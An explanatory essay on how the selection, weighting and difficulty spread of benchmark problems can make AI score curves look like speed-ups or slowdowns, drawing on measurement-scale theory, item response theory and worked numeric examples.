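# How the choice and grouping of benchmark problems shape curves of AI progress

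## The claim that benchmark scores give a distorted picture of progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as exam questions, programming tasks or visual puzzles, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. The score is usually the share of problems the model gets right. Developers and outside researchers run new models on the same benchmarks year after year. A score curve plots the scores against the models' release dates.

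Benchmark makers want to measure a capability, such as skill at mathematics or at writing software. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so researchers picture it as a position on a line and infer a model's position from its answers. Much of the argument about how fast AI is advancing relies on curves of benchmark scores. Some critics accept the scores but doubt the shape of the curves, because the same models could have produced a curve with different bends if the makers had chosen other problems, or grouped and weighted the same problems differently.

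The newsletter Understanding AI traces language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to astronomy. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best language model when the test came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o got 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. Scores therefore rose more than 42 points in about three years, then fewer than 4 points in the next two. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%, and GPT-4.1 was nearly there. On a chart, the flattening near that limit could be mistaken for a sign that language models had almost stopped improving.

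A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its solvable problems, so it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with older benchmarks more likely to be so. Saturation is the easiest distortion to spot because the maximum score is known, but the criticism about the rest of the curve is harder to check.

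### What people read off a score curve

Some people read a steepening curve as a sign that AI progress is speeding up and a flattening one as a sign that it is stalling. The research institute Epoch AI looked for such changes carefully in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three.

Others treat a score as a measure of how far AI has come toward a goal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adds up marks for ten cognitive abilities into an "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. Readers will probably conclude from these scores that AI is more than halfway to AGI.

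*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much such a fraction depends on the scoring rule. It reworks the marks for general knowledge, which covers five subjects. GPT-4 has 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth, culture. GPT-5 has the same four 100s and a 50 in culture. With an ordinary average, GPT-4 gets 80 and GPT-5 gets 90, a gain of 10 points. With a geometric average, which multiplies the marks and takes the fifth root, the same marks give GPT-4 6.3 and GPT-5 87.1, a gain of about 81. GPT-4's geometric average also depends on the number substituted for its zero, which would otherwise make the whole average zero. Substituting 0.0001 gives 6.3, while substituting 1 would give 39.8.

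Some forecasts also extend trends to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that trend extrapolation points to a general "digital worker", able to do most jobs that people do at a computer, by the early 2030s. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) extends existing benchmark curves to 2030 but does not date general intelligence this way, because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest. It also notes that AI had shown no progress to extrapolate on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of them open for decades, so the earlier scores of zero had not shown how far away success was.

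### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Each of these readings relies on arithmetic with scores, and whether that arithmetic is meaningful depends on the kind of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the standard classification of scales after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years failing to agree on whether human sensation could be measured, mostly because its members meant different things by measurement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes several kinds of scale by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

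An ordinal scale gives the order of items but not the size of the gaps between them. For example, the runner who places second in a race finishes ahead of the runner who places third, but the gap could be a fraction of a second or a minute. Any renumbering that keeps the order carries the same information, so first, second and third could become 1, 50 and 51. Mathematicians call such a renumbering a monotone transformation.

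On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the quantity measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. The two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, because the conversion only multiplies by a constant and adds another (x′ = ax + b). The zero is a convention, so something at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as something at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out.

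A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, and the only rescaling it allows is multiplying every value by a constant. Kelvin, which starts from absolute zero, is a ratio scale for temperature. The two objects just mentioned are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one's temperature is about 10% higher.

Stevens also offers a quick test. If a scale serves its purpose just as well after someone squares all its values, it is not even an interval scale. A benchmark score passes this test as a count of problems solved, since 40 solved problems are twice as many as 20. The problem arises when the score is used as a measure of capability. On an invented benchmark, the best model scores 30 out of 100 one year, 40 the next and 50 the year after. If we know only that a higher score means a more capable model, then the score, its square and its square root are equally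 good axes. The last column of the table extends a straight line through the first and third years.

| Axis | Gains in the two years | Share of the way to a perfect score | Years from the last result to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10, then 10 (steady) | 50% | 5 |
| Score squared | 700, then 900 (speeding up) | 25% | about 9.4 |
| Square root of score | 0.85, then 0.75 (slowing down) | 71% | about 3.7 |

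All three axes put the models in the same order. They disagree about everything else.

Ranking one model as more capable than another requires only an ordinal scale. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down require an interval scale, because they compare the sizes of gaps in capability. Saying that a model is "halfway to the goal" also requires an interval scale, along with agreed positions for the start and the goal. If the start means no capability at all, the claim requires a ratio scale with its zero at that point.

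Extrapolating a trend in benchmark scores can correctly predict that a score will reach 90% next year, whatever the score means, provided the trend holds. To forecast capability from the same trend, a forecaster also needs to know which score corresponds to the capability in question, and needs a reason to fit a straight line to the score rather than to its square.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who rely on it ignore both the old criticisms and decades of newer work in data analysis. Stevens did not object to psychologists averaging ordinal data, because it often led to fruitful results. This dispute does not resolve the problem with the table, because a conclusion that reverses when the axis is marked differently needs a reason for preferring one marking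 to another, whether or not one accepts the typology.

### Vaintrob's argument

Lizka Vaintrob applied this worry to AI benchmarks in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 February 2026 (Vaintrob 2026). Her LessWrong profile lists her as a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. She argues that people search score curves for speed-ups, slopes and trends, but that this mathematics yields nothing real unless the scores have natural units, which most lack.

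She criticizes benchmarks that she calls grab-bags, which are mixed collections of tasks with a summary rule such as the fraction completed. She puts several of the best-known benchmarks in this class, including FrontierMath, ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. She argues that the sizes of gains on such a benchmark can be compared only if scores are proportional to what people want to measure. (This is slightly stricter than necessary for questions of pace, which require only that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in what is being measured, not that a score of zero mean there is none of it.) Nothing about how a grab-bag is made guarantees either property, because somebody decides which tasks to include and how much each counts, often as a matter of judgement.

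She describes a benchmark as a projection of a capability dimension, much as a flat map is a projection of the globe. A projection can stretch some regions and compress others, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot in a stretched region, while a large gain barely changes it in a compressed one. Which regions are stretched or compressed depends on how the benchmark's makers sampled and grouped the problems.

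Suppose a model's capability rises by one level a year for five years, starting at level one in the first year, and the model solves every problem at or below its level. On a benchmark of 100 problems with 20 at each level, it scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If 60 of the problems are instead at level three and 10 are at each of the other levels, the scores are 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100, and the chart appears to show a breakthrough in the third year followed by a slowdown. If the 60 problems are at level five, the apparent breakthrough comes in the fifth year. Grouping problems into categories can also change the shape of the curve. If the benchmark's makers average over categories rather than over problems, each problem in a category of five counts ten times as much as each problem in a category of 50.

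The trend on a chart is therefore a property of the projection. To recover the trend in capability, an analyst would have to undo the warping, and Vaintrob's final claim is that nobody understands the warping well enough to do so. The toy case suggests why this is difficult, since a steady rise in capability through bunched problems can produce the same curve as a sudden rise through evenly spread ones. Telling them apart requires knowing where the problems lie on the capability line, which the curve does not show.

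She writes that she had not vetted the post carefully and has no real background in benchmarking or statistics. She also says she doesn't know how warped existing benchmarks are. She expects that the curve shapes people notice on grab-bag benchmarks come mostly from arbitrary features of the projection, because these benchmarks do not seem to jump or level off at the same time, and their jumps do not always match her own sense of which models were notable improvements. She calls this a weak view and says she had not checked it systematically.

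Jumps at different times on different benchmarks are weak evidence of distortion. Benchmarks that distort progress in different ways would produce them, but so would undistorted benchmarks of different skills if training improved mathematics one year and programming the next. Her argument does show, without needing data, that the score curve of a grab-bag benchmark is not enough on its own to establish how fast capability is improving. A particular benchmark may still, by luck or careful design, have an even enough mix of problems for its curve to be roughly right.

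Her other concession, that capability has no single true dimension, looks more damaging. Different tasks are hard for different models, and there may be no correct way to rank a system with excellent logic and a poor memory against one with poor logic and an excellent memory. If there is no true dimension, it is unclear what a benchmark distorts. She replies that people usually have some dimension in mind, such as coding ability or the expected path to AGI, and that one can ask about distortion relative to that.

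The physicist Ernst Mach noted the same problem with thermometers. The liquids inside them expand at different rates as they warm, so two thermometers disagree about which temperature steps are equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people have chosen a standard. One could take the same view of benchmarks and stop calling their scores distorted. Even then, anyone who uses one benchmark to claim that progress has sped up has in effect made it the standard, and should explain why they chose it over another benchmark on which the same models improve steadily.

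Epoch AI argues that solving past benchmarks came with progress in related capabilities, even where developers had tuned their models to the tests, and that there is some evidence in software engineering and biology that benchmark gains accompany real-world gains. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scores are unrelated to capability. It does not answer Vaintrob's point, because a heavily distorted score would also rise as capability rose.

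She would still use benchmarks to rank models loosely and to define and track milestones, such as whether any model can yet do a given task. She also accepts some comparisons in which the doubtful unit cancels out, such as how far one group of models lags behind another, or how quickly the cost of running a model falls. She rules out using grab-bag benchmarks to call a bump in scores a major speed-up, to say what fraction of the way to AGI we have come, or to extend trend lines. Even ranking can be unreliable, since one model can beat another on a benchmark's harder problems while losing on its easier ones.

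### From the test to the ability, and from the ability to what matters

Lewis (2026) took the argument further in *General capability*, posted on the same forum six months later, on 4 August 2026. He cites Vaintrob, thanks her for comments on a draft, and says that he wrote the post as a contractor for Forethought, so their agreement is not independent. He also distinguishes between things that her single projection combines.

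He says that interpreting a benchmark takes two steps. The first is to infer the thing measured from the measurement, such as skill at a certain kind of maths question from a mark on a maths test. The second is to get from the thing measured to what people care about, which here is being good at mathematics. Both steps work for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The second step fails when running speed is used to measure ability at football. Speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are better if all else is equal, but nobody would say that ability at football rises in proportion to speed.

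If a higher score always goes with more of the measured skill, and more of that skill always goes with more of what matters, then a higher score goes with more of what matters, even if both relationships are curved. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores are preserved only if the overall relationship between score and what matters is a straight line. Two curved relationships would have to cancel each other exactly to produce one, and there is no reason to expect that. Lewis gives the example of a maths test on which he gets 6 out of 10, you get 4 and Alice gets 3. He is probably the best of the three at maths, but it would be absurd to add that he is 50% better than you, or that his lead over you is twice your lead over Alice.

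Real links are noisy as well as curved, so they don't always preserve order. Lewis says order is likely to carry over as long as the correlations are positive. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that they put a randomly chosen pair in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.8 gives about 80%. Two such links in a row, with independent noise, have a combined correlation of 0.64, which lowers the chance to about 72%. The chance is much higher for pairs that lie far apart, but when two models have nearly equal scores, the order of those scores is weak evidence of which model is better.

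Spreading the problems more evenly, or calibrating their difficulty, would tie the score more closely to the skill of answering such problems. It would not show how that skill bears on anything outside the test, which Lewis thinks depends on the use. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, with anything less being useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero may be transformative, with later improvements a bonus. A rise from 1% to 5% would then be useless in an autopilot but very valuable in scientific research. Lewis then raises the same objection to the more elaborate measures that researchers have built to replace raw scores.

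He doesn't claim that gaps are impossible to compare. People can often tell which of two gaps is larger without being able to measure either. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger than the first, although democracy has no unit. Someone who has used three generations of a model may be able to say with similar confidence which upgrade was larger. Vaintrob similarly suggests putting sample outputs side by side to convey how much models have improved. Readers can then judge the improvement from the outputs, without relying on the spacing of the benchmark's scale.

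## How the spread of problem difficulty sets the shape of a score curve

Vaintrob describes in words how a benchmark stretches and compresses capability. Item response theory, part of psychometrics (the study of how to measure mental abilities with tests), gives a formula for this, which derives the total score from a test-taker's chance of solving each problem. Anyone who knows how hard a benchmark's problems are can use the formula to calculate the score curve that a given pace of progress would produce, but inferring the pace from the curve is much harder.

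### The response curve

Item response theory places models and problems on the same line. A model has capability C, and problem i has difficulty dᵢ, the capability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. The chance of solving the problem is

Pᵢ(C) = σ(aᵢ(C − dᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The problem's discrimination, aᵢ, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with capability. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the problem's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 5, those chances are 99.3% and 0.7%.

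The statistician Allan Birnbaum set out this logistic form in *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) as a convenient substitute for an older formula based on the normal distribution. After rescaling, the two always differ by less than one percentage point, so the choice between them as the link function makes little difference.

The expected score is the weighted sum over all the problems:

S(C) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(C).

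Here wᵢ is the number of points that problem i is worth, and the weights add up to 100. If the score is the percentage of problems solved, each of n problems is worth 100/n points. If the benchmark's makers average the category scores instead, a problem in a small category is worth more than one in a large category.

S(C) is the benchmark's response curve, which psychometricians call the test characteristic curve. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, works through a test of four problems. At a capability of 1, the chances of solving them are 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62, so the expected number solved is their sum, 2.61. Repeating this sum at every capability gives the whole curve, and Baker says there is no simpler formula for it. The curve is often a smooth S, but it can level off partway and then climb again.

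A benchmark's response curve doesn't depend on which models take the benchmark, how capable they are, or when developers release them, as long as the formula holds for all of them.

### The slope of the response curve

The derivative of σ is σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Its graph is a bump with a height of 1/4 at zero and a total area of 1. Differentiating the expected score gives

S′(C) = Σ wᵢaᵢσ′(aᵢ(C − dᵢ)).

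Each problem adds one bump to the slope, centred on its difficulty, with an area equal to its weight. Half of that area lies within about 1.1/aᵢ units of the difficulty. The slope at C is therefore the density of problem difficulties near C, smoothed by the width of the bumps. The response curve is steep where many problems have similar difficulties, because their bumps overlap, and nearly flat where there are few problems.

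As discrimination grows, the bump narrows to a spike, and the problem is solved by exactly those models whose capability is at or above its difficulty. Birnbaum treats such problems as a limiting case of the formula. On a benchmark made entirely of them, S(C) is the percentage of problems with difficulty C or lower, and its slope is no longer smoothed.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, hold the model fixed and write its score as an average of its success rate at each difficulty, weighted by the share of the benchmark's problems at that difficulty. Two benchmarks with different mixes of difficulty can therefore rank the same two models differently, even if neither benchmark contains errors.

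A score curve adds time. If capability at time t is C(t), the score is S(C(t)), and the chain rule gives its slope:

dS/dt = S′(C) × dC/dt.

The number of points a benchmark score gains per year equals the pace of AI progress, measured in units of capability gained per year, multiplied by the number of points gained per unit of capability. The benchmark's makers determine the points per unit through their choice of problems.

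Claims about speed-ups concern how the slope changes, which takes a second derivative:

d²S/dt² = S″(C)(dC/dt)² + S′(C)(d²C/dt²).

The last term is real acceleration in capability, scaled by the density of problems. The term before it is positive whenever models are moving into a range of difficulty where problems are more densely packed, even if capability is rising at a steady rate. On a benchmark with an ordinary S-shaped response curve, steady progress looks like a speed-up until the curve reaches its steepest point, and like a slowdown after that.

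### One pace of progress, three score curves

Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 10, and three benchmarks each have 100 all-or-nothing problems. The first has problems spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. The second has 60 problems between 5 and 6 and the other 40 spread evenly over the rest of the range. The third has 50 problems between 0 and 2 and 50 between 8 and 10. The table gives the expected scores.

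| Year | Even spread | 60 problems between 5 and 6 | Half at 0–2, half at 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.4 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 8.9 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 13.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 17.8 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 22.2 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 82.2 | 50 |
| 7 | 70 | 86.7 | 50 |
| 8 | 80 | 91.1 | 50 |
| 9 | 90 | 95.6 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first benchmark gains 10 points every year. The second gains about 4.4 points every year except the sixth, when it gains 60. The third rises quickly, plateaus for six years, then rises quickly again. The models and their progress are the same in every column.

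Real problems are not all-or-nothing, which makes the bends in the curves gentler but does not remove them. If every problem has a discrimination of 1, the second benchmark's largest yearly gain is about 18 points instead of 60, with gains of about 15 in the years before and after. The third benchmark still gains about 2 points a year in the middle of its plateau, compared with about 11 in each of the first two years.

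### Why a score curve cannot reveal the pace of progress

An uneven benchmark can also hide a real change of pace. Suppose capability follows C = t²/10. It still goes from 0 to 10 in ten years, but it accelerates throughout, from a standstill to two units a year. Suppose also that the benchmark has 31.6√C problems at or below each difficulty C, which makes 100 problems up to difficulty 10. The score after t years is then

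31.6 × √(t²/10) = 10t.

This is a straight line of 10 points a year, the same as the first column of the table, because the number of problems per unit of capability falls exactly as fast as progress speeds up. The first unit takes 3.2 years and covers about 32 problems, while the last takes half a year and covers about 5.

The same method works for any rising score curve and any account of how capability rose over the period, such as steady growth, acceleration or a sudden leap. The account reproduces the curve perfectly if all-or-nothing problems are placed so that, at every date, the percentage of them at or below the account's capability level equals the observed score. Statisticians say that the pace of progress is not identifiable from such data, because different values of it fit equally well. More models or more precise scores would not help, since every account already fits every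 point.

A real benchmark has only one set of difficulties, so most of these accounts are false, but we can't tell which ones from the score curve. The curve does give information about the order of abilities. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom point out that in many widely used item response models, people with higher total scores tend to have more of the underlying ability.

### What would add information

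Knowing the problems' difficulties would help most, because it would give S′(C) directly, and dividing the slope of the score curve by S′(C) gives the pace of progress. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks. For most of them, they ran 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters up to 32 times on each problem. They then fitted the logistic formula with the same discrimination for every problem and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1.

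Sun and colleagues measure unevenness as the average distance, as a fraction of the full range, that the problems would have to move to be evenly spread. It was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. They report 0.148 for the programming benchmark HumanEval, 0.164 for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 0.178 for ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The two uneven benchmarks invented for the table above would get about 0.13 and 0.15, so unevenness that large is common, although the same number can describe quite different shapes.

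They also prove a limit on how much the unevenness can change the gap between two models' scores. Suppose the difference between the models' success rates changes with difficulty at a rate of no more than L over the full range. The gap between their scores then differs from the gap on an evenly spread benchmark by at most L times the unevenness. For MATH-500, with L equal to 50 percentage points, the limit is about 8 points, so a gain well above that cannot come from uneven difficulties alone. If the models differ only in a narrow band of difficulty, however, L is large and the limit is too loose to rule out much.

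Eight of the benchmarks had an empty stretch covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to such a gap can fail to show up in the score, however often one repeats the test. This cannot happen under the logistic formula, where greater capability raises the chance of success on every problem at least slightly. On AIME24 and AIME25, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five largest gaps together cover about half the range. Thirty problems scattered at random would leave about 44% of the range in their five largest gaps, so most of the problem is the benchmarks' small size. HumanEval's problems are more clearly bunched. If its 164 problems were scattered at random, the five largest gaps would cover about 13% of the range, but they actually cover 42%.

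If all 12 models fail a problem, the results show that it is hard but not how hard, and the estimate of its difficulty has to rely on statistical assumptions. Because the hardest and easiest problems set the ends of the scale, the measured gaps also depend partly on those assumptions.

Even without a full set of difficulty estimates, results for each problem show where a change in score came from. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on 2,492 questions about Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling based on birth dates. All six models correctly answered the same 44.9% of the questions, and all six missed another 8.2%, so the remaining 47% produced all the differences between their scores. This doesn't prove that the difficulties form two clumps, since six models of similar capability would find most problems on an evenly spread benchmark either easy or impossible.

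Benchmarks that have been run on many of the same models provide a different kind of check. Suppose benchmarks A and B measure the same capability. Their score curves have slopes S′_A(C) × dC/dt and S′_B(C) × dC/dt, so dividing one by the other cancels the pace of progress and leaves the ratio of their problem densities. If A jumps in a year when B rises as usual, A has more problems relative to B at that level of capability than at other levels. If both jump, capability may have risen unusually fast, or both benchmarks may have many problems at that level, and the comparison can't show which. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this overlap to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

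Part of the capability scale is a matter of convention, even with complete results on every problem. Adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the discriminations. These choices are as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Birnbaum describes a more serious choice. An analyst may pick any rising curve to link capability to success on any one problem, because that choice defines the capability scale. The curves for all the other problems are then empirical claims that the data can contradict. So when an analyst finds that capability rose steadily, the finding applies to the scale that makes the problems' curves logistic.

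### Floors, ceilings and flat problems

The basic formula assumes that a hopeless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Multiple-choice questions break the first assumption, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right answer sometimes. Faulty questions break the second. A fuller formula is

Pᵢ(C) = c + (u − c)σ(aᵢ(C − dᵢ)),

where c is the chance of success by guessing and u is the highest chance that any model can reach. Birnbaum included the floor, and Barton and Lord proposed an upper limit in 1981. Together they multiply the slope by u − c. With four options and no faults, for example, c is 0.25 and the benchmark loses a quarter of its sensitivity at every capability. GPT-3's 43.9% on the four-option benchmark MMLU is what a model would get by knowing about 25% of the answers and guessing the rest.

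A floor compresses differences between weak models most, which can create misleading patterns. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed about 14 million answers from 1,000 models with downloadable weights to test whether stronger models lose more ground as science and mathematics questions require deeper reasoning. A correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and its sensitivity to reasoning depth initially suggested a clear yes. They then simulated models with no such pattern but with a 25% guessing floor and got a correlation of −0.90, so the floor alone could have produced the whole result. When they built the floor into their formula, only a small effect remained.

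*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four ways a problem can be faulty: the answer key is wrong, the grading is wrong or inconsistent, the question has several defensible answers, or the problem tests something other than the intended skill. Faults can lower the highest achievable score, and some can also make better models do worse on a problem. A wrong answer key may have this effect because better models are more likely to give the correct answer, which is then marked wrong.

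How much progress the last few points represent depends on the benchmark's maximum score. In points per year, MMLU scores rose only 13% as fast from 2023 to 2025 as from 2020 to 2023. If MMLU as a whole has a logistic response curve with a floor of 25%, each score corresponds to a capability, and the pace of capability growth depends on the assumed maximum score. The table uses capability units in which the curve has a discrimination of 1.

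| Assumed maximum score | Units gained per year, 2020–2023 | Units gained per year, 2023–2025 | Later pace as a share of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22% |
| 93.5% | 1.04 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 91.5% | 1.14 | 0.71 | 63% |

Progress slows in every row, but by very different amounts. Lowering the ceiling from 93.5% to 91.5% raises the later pace from 40% to 63% of the earlier pace. Few benchmark makers know their share of faulty problems to within two points, so the top of a score curve is a poor place to measure pace.

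Low discrimination distorts the curve differently, by blurring clusters and gaps in problem difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a flat curve for a problem means even some highly capable models fail it. The score on such problems rises gradually over a wide range of capability. If every problem has discrimination a, the response curve is the same as if the problems were all-or-nothing and each difficulty were shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.8/a. With a discrimination of 1, a cluster or gap much narrower than two units barely shows.

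A shallow response curve can therefore mean that the problems vary widely in difficulty or that the chance of solving each one rises slowly with ability. Ho and colleagues fit a single slope to each benchmark and interpret it as the spread in difficulty of its tasks, but the slope reflects both factors. The practical result is similar either way for someone tracking progress. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while benchmarks with shallow curves can separate models over a wider range.

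Discrimination (*a*) also limits how misleading a jump in the score can be. Even if all the problems are equally difficult, raising the score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 2.8/*a*. An analyst who knows the discrimination can therefore rule out that such a jump came from almost no progress. This reasoning fails if the problems do not behave independently.

### Problems that share one missing skill

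Vaintrob gives the example of a 300-problem benchmark on which a new model suddenly solves 60 more problems than the last one, raising the score by 20 percentage points. The new training method may have improved mathematical ability in general, or the 60 problems may have been fundamentally similar, all requiring one skill that the last model lacked and the new one has.

Item response theory normally rules out the second case by assuming local independence: among models of the same capability, success on one problem doesn't help predict success on another. This assumption is false if 60 problems need the same trick, because a model will probably solve either all of them or none.

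If models always acquire the missing skill at a certain level of capability, the response curve still works, because the cluster is equivalent to 60 problems at one difficulty, like the packed benchmark in the earlier example. But a model may also acquire the skill because its developers happened to add the right training data. The date of the jump then depends on that decision, and two models with the same general capability can score 20 points apart.

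Clusters also make scores much less certain than they would be with the same number of independent problems. Suppose equally capable models each have an even chance of solving each of the 300 problems. If the problems are independent, the models' scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If each model instead solves either all or none of a cluster of 60 problems, the standard deviation is 10.3 points, about the same as for a benchmark of only 23 independent problems.

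MMLU's 14,042 questions are clustered by design. They come from 57 subjects, and questions within a subject share a topic, a source and a format. Paquin and Jain treat the effective sample size as closer to 57 than to 14,042. In one test, they compared how well features of a question's text predict its difficulty inside and outside science and mathematics. The p-value for the difference was below 0.0001 when they treated the questions as independent, but 0.08 when they kept each subject's questions together.

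Vaintrob's two cases can usually be distinguished by the results on individual problems. After a general improvement, the newly solved problems should come from many topics and mostly be ones that earlier models came close to solving. After a model gains a single skill, the newly solved problems should resemble each other, and results on the other 240 problems should hardly change. A jump caused by a single skill may still matter a great deal if the skill is useful outside the benchmark, but the size of the jump depends on how many problems of that type the benchmark's makers happened to include.

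### One capability and one order of difficulty

The response curve treats capability as a single number. Benchmark data support this as an approximation, because models that score higher on one benchmark usually score higher on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

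Part of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes, and this raises the correlations. Two unrelated skills would look like one if developers had improved both every year. A single number may therefore describe several years of progress well but the difference between two successive models badly. The differences between successive models make up the bends in a score curve.

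Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single dimension can explain, and what it leaves out. The main component accounted for about half the variation. A second component, only borderline significant, separated out models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it. The post distinguishes two explanations for the main component. In the "deep" explanation, one ability underlies success at everything. In the "contingent" one, developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce nearly the same scores, but if the contingent explanation is right, a change in developers' priorities can change the shape of a score curve without any change in their overall rate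 of progress.

MMLU shows a similar pattern within one benchmark. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability on its science and mathematics questions and ability on the rest, so a single number loses little information about most models. The exceptions were mainly models tuned for reasoning, which did better on science and mathematics than their other results would suggest. People hope to detect new training methods in a score curve, but these methods also tend to move models away from the usual relationship between the two abilities.

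The formula also assumes that each problem is equally difficult for every model. If that were true, and problems were all-or-nothing, a stronger model would solve everything a weaker one solves, and more. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting regions in an image, and found that the sets of problems they solved overlapped only weakly. But the best model solved only nine, so the weak overlap may just reflect a few lucky successes on very hard problems, which would not be expected to coincide. The comparison with people is stronger evidence that difficulty depends on the solver. People averaged 96% on the same problems, so human judgements of difficulty would have been useless for predicting this benchmark's response curve.

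*Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested ten models on spatial and physical reasoning, also found that their overall ranking did not carry over to single problems. Some of this is compatible with the formula. For example, a flat problem might have difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and a sharp one difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A model at capability −1 then has a 38% chance of solving the flat problem and a 5% chance of solving the sharp one. For a model at capability 2, the chances are 73% and 95%. The flat problem is easier for the first model and the sharp problem is easier for the second, although the same formula gives all four chances.

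Real differences in the order of difficulty are more damaging, because difficulties estimated from old models might not apply to new ones. Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models at random into two halves, and the difficulties estimated from each half had a correlation of 0.99. This shows that the estimates are precise, but not that they will hold for later models, because both halves came from the same leaderboard and contained many closely related models. A better test would estimate difficulties from one generation of models and check them against the next.

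If there are two capabilities, the chain rule has a term for each:

dS/dt = (∂S/∂C₁)(dC₁/dt) + (∂S/∂C₂)(dC₂/dt).

Suppose a benchmark has 80 mathematics problems and 20 programming problems, each spread evenly over ten units of the relevant skill. If both skills improve by one unit a year, the score rises by 10 points a year. If developers then shift their effort, so that mathematics improves by half a unit a year and programming by one and a half, the score rises by only 7 points a year. Whether AI progress has slowed depends on how much weight one gives each skill, and the benchmark's makers set those weights for the score when they chose 80 mathematics problems and 20 programming problems.

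## How problems are chosen for a benchmark, and what each method does to the curve

The spacing of a benchmark's problems by difficulty sets the shape of its response curve. Some makers plan that spacing. FrontierMath has difficulty tiers, and the research organisation METR uses tasks of different lengths. Most makers instead adopt a rule for accepting problems, often for practical reasons, and the rule determines how difficult the accepted problems are.

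### Collecting what is available

The easiest method is to reuse problems that people wrote for another purpose. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes two such benchmarks on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. AIME 2025 contains all 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from three competitive programming websites.

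AIME 2025 keeps every problem from the contest, so the contest's setters determined how difficulty is distributed. Setters want to distinguish between entrants, so they write most problems near the entrants' level. If the same problems were hard for models and people, models' scores would rise steeply as they passed that level and change little before or after it. Since different problems are often hard for models than for people, the real curve may be more gradual or more uneven.

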